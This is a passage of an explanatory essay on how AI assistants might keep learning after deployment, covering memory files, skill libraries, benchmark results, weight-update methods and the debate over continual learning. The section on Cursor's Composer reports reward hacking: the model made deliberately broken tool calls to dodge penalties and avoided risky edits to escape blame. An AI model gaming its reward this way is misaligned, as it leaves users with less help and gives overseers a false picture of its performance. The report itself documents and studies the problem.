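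The model or the harness has to decide that a comment is worth saving, and it can miss one just because the session was short. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, a guide to the memory feature of its programming assistant Codex, the software skips short-lived sessions, so a correction made in a two-minute exchange may not be saved.

The model then writes the lesson down, perhaps too broadly. For example, "Put the recommendation first" is right for board reports, but following it in a press release would annoy the same editor.

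The model has to fit a new note in among older ones. If it rewrites the whole file to do so, it can drop details that took months to collect.

Next month the harness has to retrieve the note. Some harnesses load the whole file. Others turn the new request and every stored note into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and fetch the notes whose embeddings are closest to the request's. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

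similarity = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

Here q is the embedding of the request and m is the embedding of a note. A value of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. The measure finds notes on the same topic, which aren't always the notes that help. The request "Draft the March report" might bring back a note about the February report's deadline and miss the one about the board.

Even with the right note in its context window, the model may overlook it, or follow its wording but miss its purpose. Finally, someone has to correct or delete notes that are no longer true. If the client starts to allow "%" in tables, a system that sees only a contradiction might delete the "per cent" rule altogether and then use "%" in the body text, where it is still wrong.

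### Four kinds of memory

The simplest kind is a project instruction file, such as the one users write for Claude Code. The harness loads it every session, so retrieval can't pick the wrong note. Anthropic advises users to add a line when Claude makes the same mistake twice, or when a new teammate would need the same information. It also advises keeping the file under 200 lines. Rules for one part of a project can go in separate files that load only when Claude opens matching files. The drawback is that a person has to notice the lesson and write it down.

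*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) automates this for conversations. After each exchange, a language model reads the new pair of messages, the ten messages before it and a summary of the conversation, and extracts facts that may matter later. For each fact, the harness finds the ten most similar stored memories. The model then adds the fact, updates an existing memory, deletes a memory that the fact contradicts, or does nothing. Another version stores facts as a network of people, places and relationships. It marks outdated relationships as invalid instead of deleting them, so the system can still answer questions about the past.

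Mem0 used over 90 per cent fewer tokens than rereading the full conversation. But the test conversations averaged 26,000 tokens, less than the 40,000 estimated above for one day of an employee's work.

Short facts work better for recording preferences than for recording methods. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system of the same name, ACE, that is meant for methods. It was a response to a failure in an earlier system, which had the model rewrite all its notes after every task. On a test in which agents operate simulated apps such as email, the notes had reached 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it had scored without notes.

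ACE therefore never rewrites all its notes at once. It keeps a "playbook" of separate bullet points, each with a count of how often it helped or misled. One copy of the model, the Generator, attempts a task and flags the bullets that helped or misled it. Another, the Reflector, works out what went right and wrong, and a Curator turns this into a few new or amended bullets. Ordinary code then merges them into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. This is a sensible way to address the collapse, but keeping the notes in order doesn't guarantee learning. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Mem0 gained as much as the same model did with its full history, while ACE gained less than half as much.

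A skill is a reusable procedure, usually written as a document that describes when to use it and what steps to follow. It can also include programs. Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent covered in the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), saves working programs and combines them into longer ones. With a saved program, the model doesn't need to interpret a paragraph of advice correctly each time.

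### What Claude Code and Codex save by default

Commercial programming assistants mix these kinds. Claude Code takes its own notes by default, according to *Claude Code Memory*, a user's guide to the feature. The notes include build commands, test conventions, code style and remarks on a project's architecture, according to *DevTools Summary* by Engineer's Codex. A short index loads at the start of each session, and the model opens more detailed files when it needs them.

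OpenAI was more cautious with Codex. According to its documentation as of May 2026, memories were off by default and unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland at launch. Once a user turns them on, Codex saves preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions and known pitfalls. It saves them in the background after a session has been idle for a while, so a new session started right away may not have the latest lesson. OpenAI tells teams to put any rule that must always apply in a shared instruction file instead.

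### Whether a skill library beats plain history

*ContinualSkillBench* tests whether agents benefit from writing their own skills. It has five sequences of 100 tasks, in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The tasks run roughly from easy to hard, in an order meant to let skills from earlier tasks help with later ones. After each task the agent receives feedback and may create or revise a skill. The baseline is a run in which the agent keeps nothing from one task to the next.

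Across three models and five fields, keeping the past raised the average score in 13 of 15 cases, by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. To separate the effect of the skills from that of the history and feedback, the researchers also ran GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in three of the fields with no way to write skills:

| What the agent kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| History and feedback | 0.585 |
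| History, feedback and its own skills | 0.582 |

So the skill library did not improve results on average. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on questions that require an exact answer rose from 32 per cent to 86 per cent, whether or not it had skills. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected format, since a correct answer in the wrong format gets no credit.

The effect of skills depended on the kind of task, which the average doesn't show. On exact-answer questions, agents did better with skills in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. On open-ended answers marked against a list of criteria, they did better without skills in five of six. Written procedures seem to help when there is one right way to do a task and hinder otherwise.

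Skills could still be useful, because the comparison was with a history that fit in the agent's context window. Over a longer project, the history would outgrow the window, and saved skills might be most of what the agent had left.

### Finding a lesson and using it well

When an agent with a memory fails, it may not have found the right lesson, or the lesson may have been bad. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures these two problems separately on 20 kinds of task, such as filling in court forms and fixing security bugs, with 100 variants in all. It uses tasks that an agent usually fails without instructions but can do with a skill written by a person.

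Six models wrote skills by four methods, each starting from one example. A model could write the skill in one go, revise it after trying the task, question a "teacher" that had the human-written skill, or follow Anthropic's Skill Creator procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did every task, so differences in the results came mainly from the skills. The figures below are averages over the six models.

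| Source of the skills | Key points covered | Skills the agent used | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | – | – | 10% |
| Written in one go | 37% | 71% | 30% |
| Revised after self-review | 37% | 67% | 31% |
| Revised with a teacher | 40% | 60% | 27% |
| Skill Creator | 41% | 84% | 27% |
| Written by people | 93% | 88% | 75% |

The agent used the Skill Creator's skills almost as often as the human-written ones but solved about a third as many tasks with them, so finding the skill was not the main problem. The generated skills left out more than half of what the agent needed to know. They worked about as well on new variants, so they weren't too closely tied to the example they came from. But the agent only had to choose among the few skills written for each task, so the test is weak evidence about searching a library of hundreds.

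A model didn't reliably write better skills by reviewing its own work. In a longer trial on office tasks, Zhong and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 revise its skills over four rounds. Accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply when the model reviewed its own work, but kept rising when a teacher answered its questions. That fits Patel's emphasis on feedback, but the trial covered only one model and one group of tasks, and the teacher had the ideal instructions, which few real managers have. In the main results, the teacher's help didn't raise the average.

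*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes retrieval from the comparison by keeping all the relevant experience in the context window. One of its tests teaches a model a calculation, then gives it the same kind of calculation with new inputs. After its first attempt, the model receives either the correct answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code.

Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94 per cent of the new problems after the full explanation and 6 per cent after the answer alone. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 78 and 34 per cent. All seven models did better with the full explanation, by 32 to 90 percentage points. So a memory that keeps results without the working can be nearly useless, even when the harness retrieves the right entry every time. Cheng and colleagues didn't separate the explanation from the code, so the models may have been adapting the code they were given without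 understanding why it worked.

### What happens to lessons when the work changes

A lesson that is correct when the agent saves it can also become harmful later. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this by running Gemini 3.6 Flash on four task sequences in which the work changed after every 50 tasks. Some changes were mild, such as a move to a different database, while others took the agent from simulated science experiments to operating software tools. Nobody told the agent when the work had changed, and its only feedback was whether it had succeeded.

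One comparison covered three ways of learning without changing the model's weights. ReasoningBank saves a short lesson after each task and, for each new task, retrieves the lesson from the most similar earlier one. GEPA rewrites a section of the instructions that the model receives on every task. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, notes, skills and even the program that runs the agent. *GDPevo* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, also includes that program among the things an agent can update from experience.

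For each kind of task, Chen and colleagues measured plasticity as the gain right after practice:

plasticity = accuracy after practising this kind of task − accuracy before any learning

They measured the damage to stability by adding two losses. One is any fall below the starting accuracy before the agent has met that kind of task, caused by lessons from other work. The other is any fall between the end of practice and the end of the sequence. The averages, in percentage points, were:

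| Method | Gain right after practice | Damage from other work | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

All three methods improved the agent's performance slightly on average. GEPA learned the most but also did the most harm, because it added each new lesson to instructions the agent used for every task. After practice on databases, for example, GEPA's instructions included looking things up before acting. This lowered accuracy by up to 6.8 points on a kind of tool task the agent had not yet seen, where it should have asked the user for missing information.

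Forgetting was worst when two kinds of tasks looked alike. The agent first worked on requests with missing information that it had to ask for, then on complete requests where unnecessary questions counted against it. GEPA learned to ask questions on the first set, which raised accuracy on the incomplete requests by 15.5 points. On the second set, it rewrote its instructions to say that the agent should act at once, and the gain on incomplete requests shrank to 2.5 points.

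Keeping the lessons separate didn't solve this. The two kinds of request had almost identical wording, so ReasoningBank retrieved a lesson from the wrong kind for 52 per cent of the incomplete requests, about what chance would produce, since each set had contributed 50 lessons. The gain on these requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5. If the right lesson adds 12.5 points and the wrong one adds nothing, retrieving the right one 48 per cent of the time would give a gain of 6 points. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from missing the right lesson, and only a little from following the wrong one.

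The two lessons are compatible, since the rule "ask if something you need is missing, and otherwise go ahead" would have covered both. The agents wrote down what had worked but not the condition that made it work. A person starting the second set of tasks might make the same mistake at first, but a manager would probably explain the difference.

Forgetting also varied from one task sequence to another. When the work moved from science experiments to tools and then databases, GEPA kept its earlier sections word for word and lost nothing from them. In another sequence, it condensed seven sections of database advice into one, and a 4-point gain on one of the databases disappeared.

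### When more experience lowers performance

It seems odd that an agent could do worse because it has more experience to draw on. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, found this by showing models the full records of their most recent successful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, solved these shares of its tasks:

| Past successes shown | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
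| Database tasks | 19% | 41% | 73% | 75% | 77% | 78% |
| Operating-system tasks | 43% | 46% | 50% | 50% | 42% | 44% |

Adding more records always helped on the database tasks, where records are short, but on the operating-system tasks the benefit peaked early and then vanished. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, solved 82 per cent of the database tasks without any records and only 71 per cent with four. Zheng and colleagues blame irrelevant material and long inputs, which is plausible because the harness picked recent records regardless of relevance.

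They partly fixed this by splitting up the records. With 16 records in one prompt, Llama-3.1-8B solved 61 per cent of a set of database tasks. When it answered each task 16 times, with one record in each prompt, and the final answer was chosen by vote, it solved 75 per cent. Voting often helps by itself, so not all of the improvement comes from the shorter prompts.

Those models are old and small, and the success of full histories in *Continual Learning Bench* suggests that stronger models cope much better with a lot of past work. More recent research has found problems mainly in how agents condense experience or choose from it. When Zhong and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 write office skills from three examples instead of one, accuracy fell from 57 to 23 per cent. With five examples it was 28 per cent. The model wrote fewer and less detailed skills, apparently because it was looking for advice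 that would fit every example. In *ContinualSkillBench*, GPT-4o built a larger skill library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often, because many were too narrow to be worth reusing. One of the *ContinualSkillBench* researchers told a reader that retrieving records of past tasks had so far done worse than leaving the plain history in the context window.

Choosing the right lesson also gets harder as a collection becomes unbalanced. Suppose an agent has 150 lessons from one kind of job and 50 from another, and its similarity measure can't tell the jobs apart. When doing the rarer job, it would retrieve the wrong kind of lesson about three times in four. Each new lesson from the common job would make the agent slightly worse at the rarer one, even if every lesson was true.

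### The case for keeping lessons in files

Even so, external memory is easy for people to inspect and correct. A manager can open a file, see that the assistant has wrongly recorded January as the start of the financial year, and fix it in seconds. If the team keeps its instruction files under version control, it can also see who added a line and restore the previous version if the new one causes trouble. The team still has to correct any reports the assistant wrote using the bad rule.

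Files also remain usable when the model changes, so a company that replaces its model every few months does not have to teach each new one from scratch. Zhang and colleagues list this portability among the reasons for adapting a system through text, and *SkillLearnBench* provides some evidence for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 38.5 per cent of the tasks using skills that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had written with the Skill Creator, almost exactly as many as it solved with the best set it wrote for itself.

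Organisations have long kept knowledge this way, in manuals, checklists and notes for new staff. They already employ people to keep these documents correct, and an agent can read them too. Anthropic also lets a company load one instruction file into every Claude Code session on its employees' machines, and individual users can't switch it off. If one employee's assistant finds that a supplier's invoices count tax twice, the company can add this to the file, and every employee's assistant can use it the same day.

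That sharing isn't automatic, though. Claude Code keeps the notes it writes for itself on one user's machine, and Codex's memories are local too. Someone has to notice that a private note would help the whole team and copy it into the shared file.

### Gains that are hard to write down

People who know a job well can write down more of what they know than one might expect. In *SkillLearnBench*, human-written skills raised success on creative and media tasks, including poems and posters, from zero to 67 per cent. But programs marked these tasks, so a poem could pass by following rules that a program can check. Passing doesn't show that anyone would want to read the poem, which is a judgement editors learn to make over years.

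An assistant can save examples when it can't state the rule behind them. An editor may not be able to explain why an opening paragraph is dull, but twenty drafts with her corrections show much of her judgement. This may be why agents in *ContinualSkillBench* usually gave better open-ended answers with their full history alone than with skills added to it. But examples take up far more space than rules, and the model has to work out the pattern again each time it reads them.

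Knowing where to apply a lesson is harder still. In another of Cheng and colleagues' tests, a model reads a strange story and can ask up to 20 questions to find out what really happened. One useful lesson is to check early whether an important object is what it seems. That lesson is easy to write down, but the model still has to work out which object to check in the next story. With six solved stories in view, only one of five models clearly improved on a new story. That model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, went from 24 points out of 100 to 37. It scored about 86 when it could also read a model dialogue for the story it was solving.

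Cheng and colleagues also had models run a simulated vending machine for a year. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro kept buying products too big for the machine's small slots, a mistake that a one-line note might have prevented. Kimi K2.6 found a way to make money but didn't keep it up. Its earnings fell from $5.89 a day over the first three months to $2.86 over the last three, because it waited more and restocked less. It's hard to see what note would have prevented that decline, other than a reminder to keep doing what had worked.

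## Updating the weights while a system is in use

Training on an editor's corrected drafts could store her judgement in a model's weights instead of in a file. Running the training is often the easy part. Someone has to decide beforehand which work is good enough to learn from, and check afterwards that the training hasn't damaged the model's existing abilities.

### From a day's work to a changed model

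Suppose a developer wants its model to learn from the client's monthly reports. The harness has to record each request, the draft, and what the editor did with it. A person or a program judges the draft. The developer then turns the good work into training examples, for instance by pairing the original request with the version the editor approved. Training on these examples changes some or all of the weights. If the new version does no worse on older tasks, the developer deploys it.

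*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that automates most of this behind an ordinary chat interface. It saves each conversation with a score from an automatic checker, trains LoRA weights on random batches of recent conversations, and loads the result into the running system. In 100 test scenarios, another model tried to talk the prototype out of its instructions and changed tactics as the prototype improved. With the best of three training methods, the prototype's success rate rose from 27 to 75 per cent.

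Real work also happens only once, while many training methods have the model attempt the same task several times and compare the results. An assistant can't send a client eight versions of a report to see which one she likes. Fallah and colleagues addressed this by using each conversation in many updates. That helped up to a point, after which training became unstable because the older conversations no longer reflected how the current model behaved.

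A model can also help to design its own training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a small model proposed 15 ways of training itself on each of a few visual puzzles. The researchers tested each proposal on a separate copy of the model and rewarded the proposals that led the copy to solve the puzzle. After this practice, 72.5 per cent of the model's proposals led to a correct answer, up from 20 per cent. But the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right training, and testing each proposal required a separate training run.

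### Deciding which work was good

There is no automatic test for whether an opening paragraph is dull, so a developer has to rely on the model's assessment of its own work or on how people react to it.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested how long a model can learn this way. A very small model, with 0.6 billion weights, handled 30 shopping requests a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained its LoRA weights on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Its exam score started at about 13 out of 100, and the averages after that depended on the judge:

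| Who judged the attempts | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user's reaction | 45 | 23 |

Self-judging worked almost as well as knowing the true outcome for a week, then failed. In a separate trial lasting a simulated year, models that judged themselves after hearing from the user ended at 5, while the model that learned from true outcomes ended at 61. When a self-judging model accepts a failure, it trains on that failure and then judges the next day's work.

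Performance collapsed faster when users were polite. Kongsilp built a separate model to interpret users' reactions, then made the simulated users behave more like real people, who often thank an assistant for trying and then leave. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, each after learning from one to three failures that had ended in warm thanks. An improved version of the model first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this version, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, because they had too few lessons to learn from, although those lessons were still accurate.

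Some users can't tell whether the work was good. In a customer-service test, the customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking, and 80 per cent of the model's lessons came from failures that customers had thanked it for. Late feedback is also hard to use, because if a client leaves in June, there is little to show which of the earlier reports was at fault.

The shopping model learned something quite narrow. At first it bought something on only 19 per cent of the exam tasks. Learning from true outcomes raised that to 99 per cent, but the products matched the requests no better than before. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how bad lessons build up, but weak evidence about whether a model could learn an editor's taste. Larger models may also judge their own work more accurately.

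### Training a model on its own improved answers

Even with good examples, training can damage abilities the model already has. The usual method, supervised finetuning, trains the model to reproduce an expert's text word for word. That text may differ greatly from what the model would have written, so the training can change much more than the skill being taught.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the model's in-context learning to make a gentler target. One copy of the model, the student, sees only a request x. Another copy, the teacher, sees the request and an expert's example c. The student writes a response y, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

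L(θ) = D(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c)) = average of [log π_θ(y|x) − log π(y|x, c)]

Here π is the probabilities a model gives to possible responses, and the average is over responses the student writes. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. Shenfeld and colleagues got better results by swapping the two sets in D. They also updated the teacher's weights slowly toward the student's. A fixed teacher fell behind the student, and one that copied the student immediately made training unstable.

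For the monthly report, the student would see only the request, while the teacher would also see a report the editor had corrected. When the student's draft reached "sales rose by 12", the teacher would give "per cent" a high probability, and training would raise the student's probability for it too. Eventually the student should write "per cent" without an example.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion weights. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on six established tests of reasoning, knowledge, programming and following instructions.

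| Training | Science questions | Older tests afterwards | Tool use | Older tests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 |
| Supervised finetuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 |

The model learned more from self-distillation than from supervised finetuning and lost far less of its existing ability. But after the science training, its score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, a drop that the average doesn't show and that could matter a good deal to an employer. With supervised finetuning, that score fell to 35.3.

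The losses are probably smaller partly because the teacher is the same model given an example, so its answers are close to what the student would write. In the tool-use test, the teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by supervised finetuning.

The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised finetuning and four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from examples. The method did worse than supervised finetuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but four points better on one with 7 billion and seven points better on one with 14 billion. That trend is encouraging for the much larger models in commercial use.

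Shenfeld and colleagues relied on expert examples and left learning from ordinary conversations to later work. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies a similar method to real chats, using the user's next message to improve the model's previous answer. It reports that the method improves instruction-following with no loss of other abilities and can also adapt a model to an individual user.

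### Forgetting over longer sequences

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on three skills in turn, and it kept the earlier ones. Later experiments had more mixed results.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. They used SDPO, which is closely related to Shenfeld's method and shows the teacher feedback or a solution. The model's score in competition mathematics rose from 33 to 56 per cent after the first stage but fell back to 34 by the end. Its tool-use score ended at 10 per cent, down from 49 before the first stage. A version whose teacher was updated more quickly to match the student collapsed after the third stage and never recovered.

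The rival method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO reached only 45 per cent in mathematics after the first stage, but it finished above the original model in every category. Wang and colleagues think this is because GRPO gives one score to a whole answer, while SDPO corrects every token and so also copies the teacher's mistakes and odd habits many times over.

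Surprisingly, SDPO was the best-performing method in *CLaaS* and forgot the least. The *CLaaS* scenarios were similar to one another, whereas Wang and colleagues switched to a new field at each stage. One client's reports are closer to the *CLaaS* case. But Wang and colleagues also found that SDPO did the most harm on tasks that partly resembled those the model had just trained on, so training on reports might still make the press releases worse.

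*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) shows that the kind of change matters too. It tested eight methods, including a version of Shenfeld's in which the teacher was the model from the previous stage. On three unrelated tasks in a row, this was the only method whose final scores were all at least as high as before training. But it did badly when facts changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. GRPO handled the changed facts much better, but it got worse at predicting share prices from company filings, where a good prediction can look wrong by chance.

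### Changing only a few memory slots

Another approach limits the damage by limiting how many weights can change. In the model that Lin and colleagues used for sparse memory finetuning, one layer is a memory with a million slots, each holding a list of numbers. Every token looks up only a few of them. Some slots matter to nearly all text, perhaps because they help with grammar, and changing those would do wide damage. The training therefore looks for slots that the new material uses heavily and other text rarely uses. It gives each slot i the score

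score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(B + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is the number of times the new material uses the slot, B is the number of batches of general text, and n(i) is how many of those batches use the slot. Lin and colleagues set B at 1,000. A slot used in all 1,000 batches scores zero, because log(1,001/1,001) is zero. For a slot used in nine, the logarithm is about 4.6. Search engines use almost the same formula to find the words that distinguish one document from others.

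For the trivia facts, training changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step. Some facts needed fewer. For example, the model could name the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* after changing just 25. Because so few slots changed, the model forgot far less than it did with full finetuning or LoRA. In another test, the model read 1,824 passages from Wikipedia one at a time. It learned as much from them as models trained with full finetuning or LoRA, and again forgot much less.

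The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Lin and colleagues used a different optimiser (the procedure that sets the size of each weight change) for their own method. When they used that optimiser for full finetuning and LoRA, those methods forgot less but also learned less. A bigger practical obstacle was that the model needed a memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already trained models and also reports fast learning with little forgetting.

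Lin and colleagues tested only facts, and they acknowledge that looking facts up is the natural solution today. They hope to extend the method to skills such as programming. It is unclear whether a habit like checking totals would fit into a few hundred slots as well as a simple fact does.

### Learning while reading

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, have the model change its weights as it reads. Its attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens or so, which keeps the cost of each new token constant however long the text gets. To retain anything older, the model treats the text as training material. It predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every thousand or so it adjusts its weights to reduce its errors:

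Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (1/b) × Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

W stands for the weights that can change, i counts the blocks of text, and b is the number of tokens in a block. ℓₜ is the error on token t, ∇ℓₜ gives the direction in which changing the weights increases that error fastest, and η sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change. Each has a fixed layer beside it to protect what the model learned in its original training.

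An ordinary model gains little from such updates because nobody prepared it for them. Tandon and colleagues therefore choose the starting weights W₀ by a second, outer round of training, which minimises the average error that the model makes while it is updating:

L(W₀) = (1/T) × Σ ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

T is the length of the text. Each token is scored with the weights the model has when it reaches that token's block. The outer training requires computing how a change in W₀ would alter all the later updates. On short texts, this makes training 3.4 times slower than training an ordinary model.

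With 3 billion weights and 128,000 tokens of text, the model predicted words slightly better than a model with full attention and processed the text 2.7 times faster. But when the researchers hid a pass key in the text, the model found it only 6 per cent of the time, against 99 per cent for full attention. The updates compress the text and lose isolated details that don't help predict anything else. Such a model might learn an editor's style from a long history but forget a date she mentioned once.

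This is closer to a context window that needs less compute than to on-the-job learning. The model starts each new text from W₀, and the experiments don't test whether saving the changed weights would help with next month's work. The updates also train the model to predict whatever text it is given, regardless of quality, so a rejected draft would count as much as the corrected one.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

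At least one company, Cursor, already updates a model's weights from everyday use. Its programming assistant runs on its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs a set of tests. It then releases the new version if the tests show that nothing has got much worse.

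Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users rather than in a simulation and found modest gains. The model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor at first threw out any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail and thereby avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

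Most users currently react within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects agents to work alone for longer. Users would then give feedback less often, but it would be clearer because they would be judging finished work.

### A shared model or one client's model

Cursor's users all share the same updated Composer model, so it gets a little better at what programmers in general want but doesn't learn the details of one team's work, such as why the team abandoned a design last spring. To teach a model those details, a developer would have to train it on one client's work and keep the resulting weights separate from the shared model.

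Cursor's method may not get enough feedback to work on that scale. Jackson and colleagues say that the rewards are noisy and that progress needs large batches. At the 40,000 tokens a day estimated earlier for one employee, a billion tokens would take 25,000 working days, or about a century. Self-distillation looks more suitable for one client because each example provides a correction for every token.

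Private learning of this kind does not seem to have reached the market yet. Cursor says only that it is exploring versions for particular organisations. Baseten, which runs models for other businesses, already puts continually trained models into production, but says its goal of a single product with hundreds of distinct models is still some way off.

Each full copy of a model's weights would take a lot of memory. Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from deeplearning.ai. At one byte per weight, a copy takes about a terabyte, and the processors have to hold every copy that is in use. LoRA needs far less memory. A square block of weights 8,192 numbers wide contains 67 million numbers. LoRA can adjust it with two strips, each 8 numbers wide and 8,192 long. Together they add 131,072 numbers, or one for every 512 in the block.

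Storage is then a small problem, but the server still has to apply the right client's LoRA weights to each request. Baseten currently merges them into the model before deployment and says its next step is to choose them for each request. Someone also has to test each new version, and a thousand clients with nightly updates would produce a thousand of them every night.

### Leakage and out-of-date tests

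If a model trains on one client's unpublished accounts and the update is shared, it might later reproduce a figure from them for a competitor. Private updates mostly avoid this risk. Differentially private training is the standard mathematical protection. According to SysArt's guide to continuous learning, it limits how much any one example can change the weights and then adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, and repeated updates use up a fixed privacy budget, after which training on that data should stop. The method also makes it harder to learn from a single correction, because it is designed to keep any one example from having much effect.

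Separate LoRA weights for each client avoid most of this, as long as the server never mixes them up. With a small model, everything can stay on the user's own machine. Kongsilp designed the shopping model for this, and a night's training took only one to four minutes on a single graphics processor. The drawback of keeping clients separate is that when one client's assistant learns something useful, no other client benefits.

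Every update also makes the model in use different from the one people tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that computing time is therefore not the only drawback of updating, because a released model gradually acquires test reports, safety reviews and outside approvals that all refer to one exact set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file. That may satisfy a rule about files, but an old safety review can't fully cover a model that now behaves differently.

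A five-hour cycle allows up to 33 versions a week, too many for human reviewers to keep up with. Cursor's automatic tests can catch a loss of programming ability, but only in the skills they cover. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes continuous weight updates as a problem of trust as well as tools, and predicts that saved memories and revised instructions will spread first because people can inspect and reverse them. LoRA offers some of the same reassurance, because a developer can undo a bad update by removing the added weights, which restores the model that people tested.

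## Whether notes and long contexts can replace weight changes

If a file or a long context window improves an assistant as much as training does, an employer should use it instead, because people can read the text and nobody has to retest the model. People disagree about how much of what a worker learns can be put into text.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that trained models are already very good at learning and adapting within a context of a million tokens. He accepted that a model needs trillions of words of training, far more than a person does, but said that the model starts from scratch. In his view, the only obstacle to longer context windows is the work of running models on such long inputs. He also expects training to become more general. Developers began reinforcement learning with simple tasks such as maths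 competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other kinds of work.

Patel disagrees with this view but explains its economics well in his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. In training, models may learn a million times less from each example than people do, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how quickly the model learns within a session, which has been improving.

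Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), he argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI progress is on. He expects someone to solve it eventually, but thinks the result will be a new type of AI. Meanwhile, he expects companies that keep scaling today's systems to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it", as Transformer quotes him. He also warns that a fast, personalised feedback loop into a company-owned AI system could lead to dystopian outcomes, and given companies' current incentives, he would rather they didn't offer one to the public.

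Lambert's prediction is about what systems do, so a stateful run can test it. All twelve systems in *Continual Learning Bench* showed positive gains, which counts somewhat in the prediction's favour. But the systems sometimes did worse with their earlier experience than without it, so "indistinguishable" is a strong word for them.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests a way to close that gap. A developer would train the model to write notes and use them later, scoring it on tasks both similar to and different from the earlier ones so that it learns when a note applies. Long notes would lower its score, because otherwise the notes would eventually outgrow the context window. This does change the weights, but only during the developer's ordinary training, when the model learns the habit of keeping good notes. The paper reports no experiment testing this proposal. It warns that such training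 might push models towards dense notes that people find hard to read, which would remove one of the best reasons for using files.

### Patel's case for the weights

In the June essay, Patel distinguishes work that AI agents can practise repeatedly from work that they can't. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming job from the same starting point, and training can reinforce whatever worked. But they can't all go through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would block them. Nobody can rerun an election or a court case, and the result may take months. So a model has to learn much of this second kind of work from a small amount of real experience.

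An optimist could accept all of that and still argue that the model will learn what it needs in its context window. Patel doubts this, partly because Amodei had blamed poor results at long context lengths on training at shorter ones. Patel asks why training on office tasks would carry over to building a business if training on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones.

He also thinks it is wasteful that serving users does almost nothing to improve the model, even though its real mistakes show up in deployment. He estimates that AI companies spend 30 to 50 per cent of their computing power on this work. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets endless case studies but never an internship.

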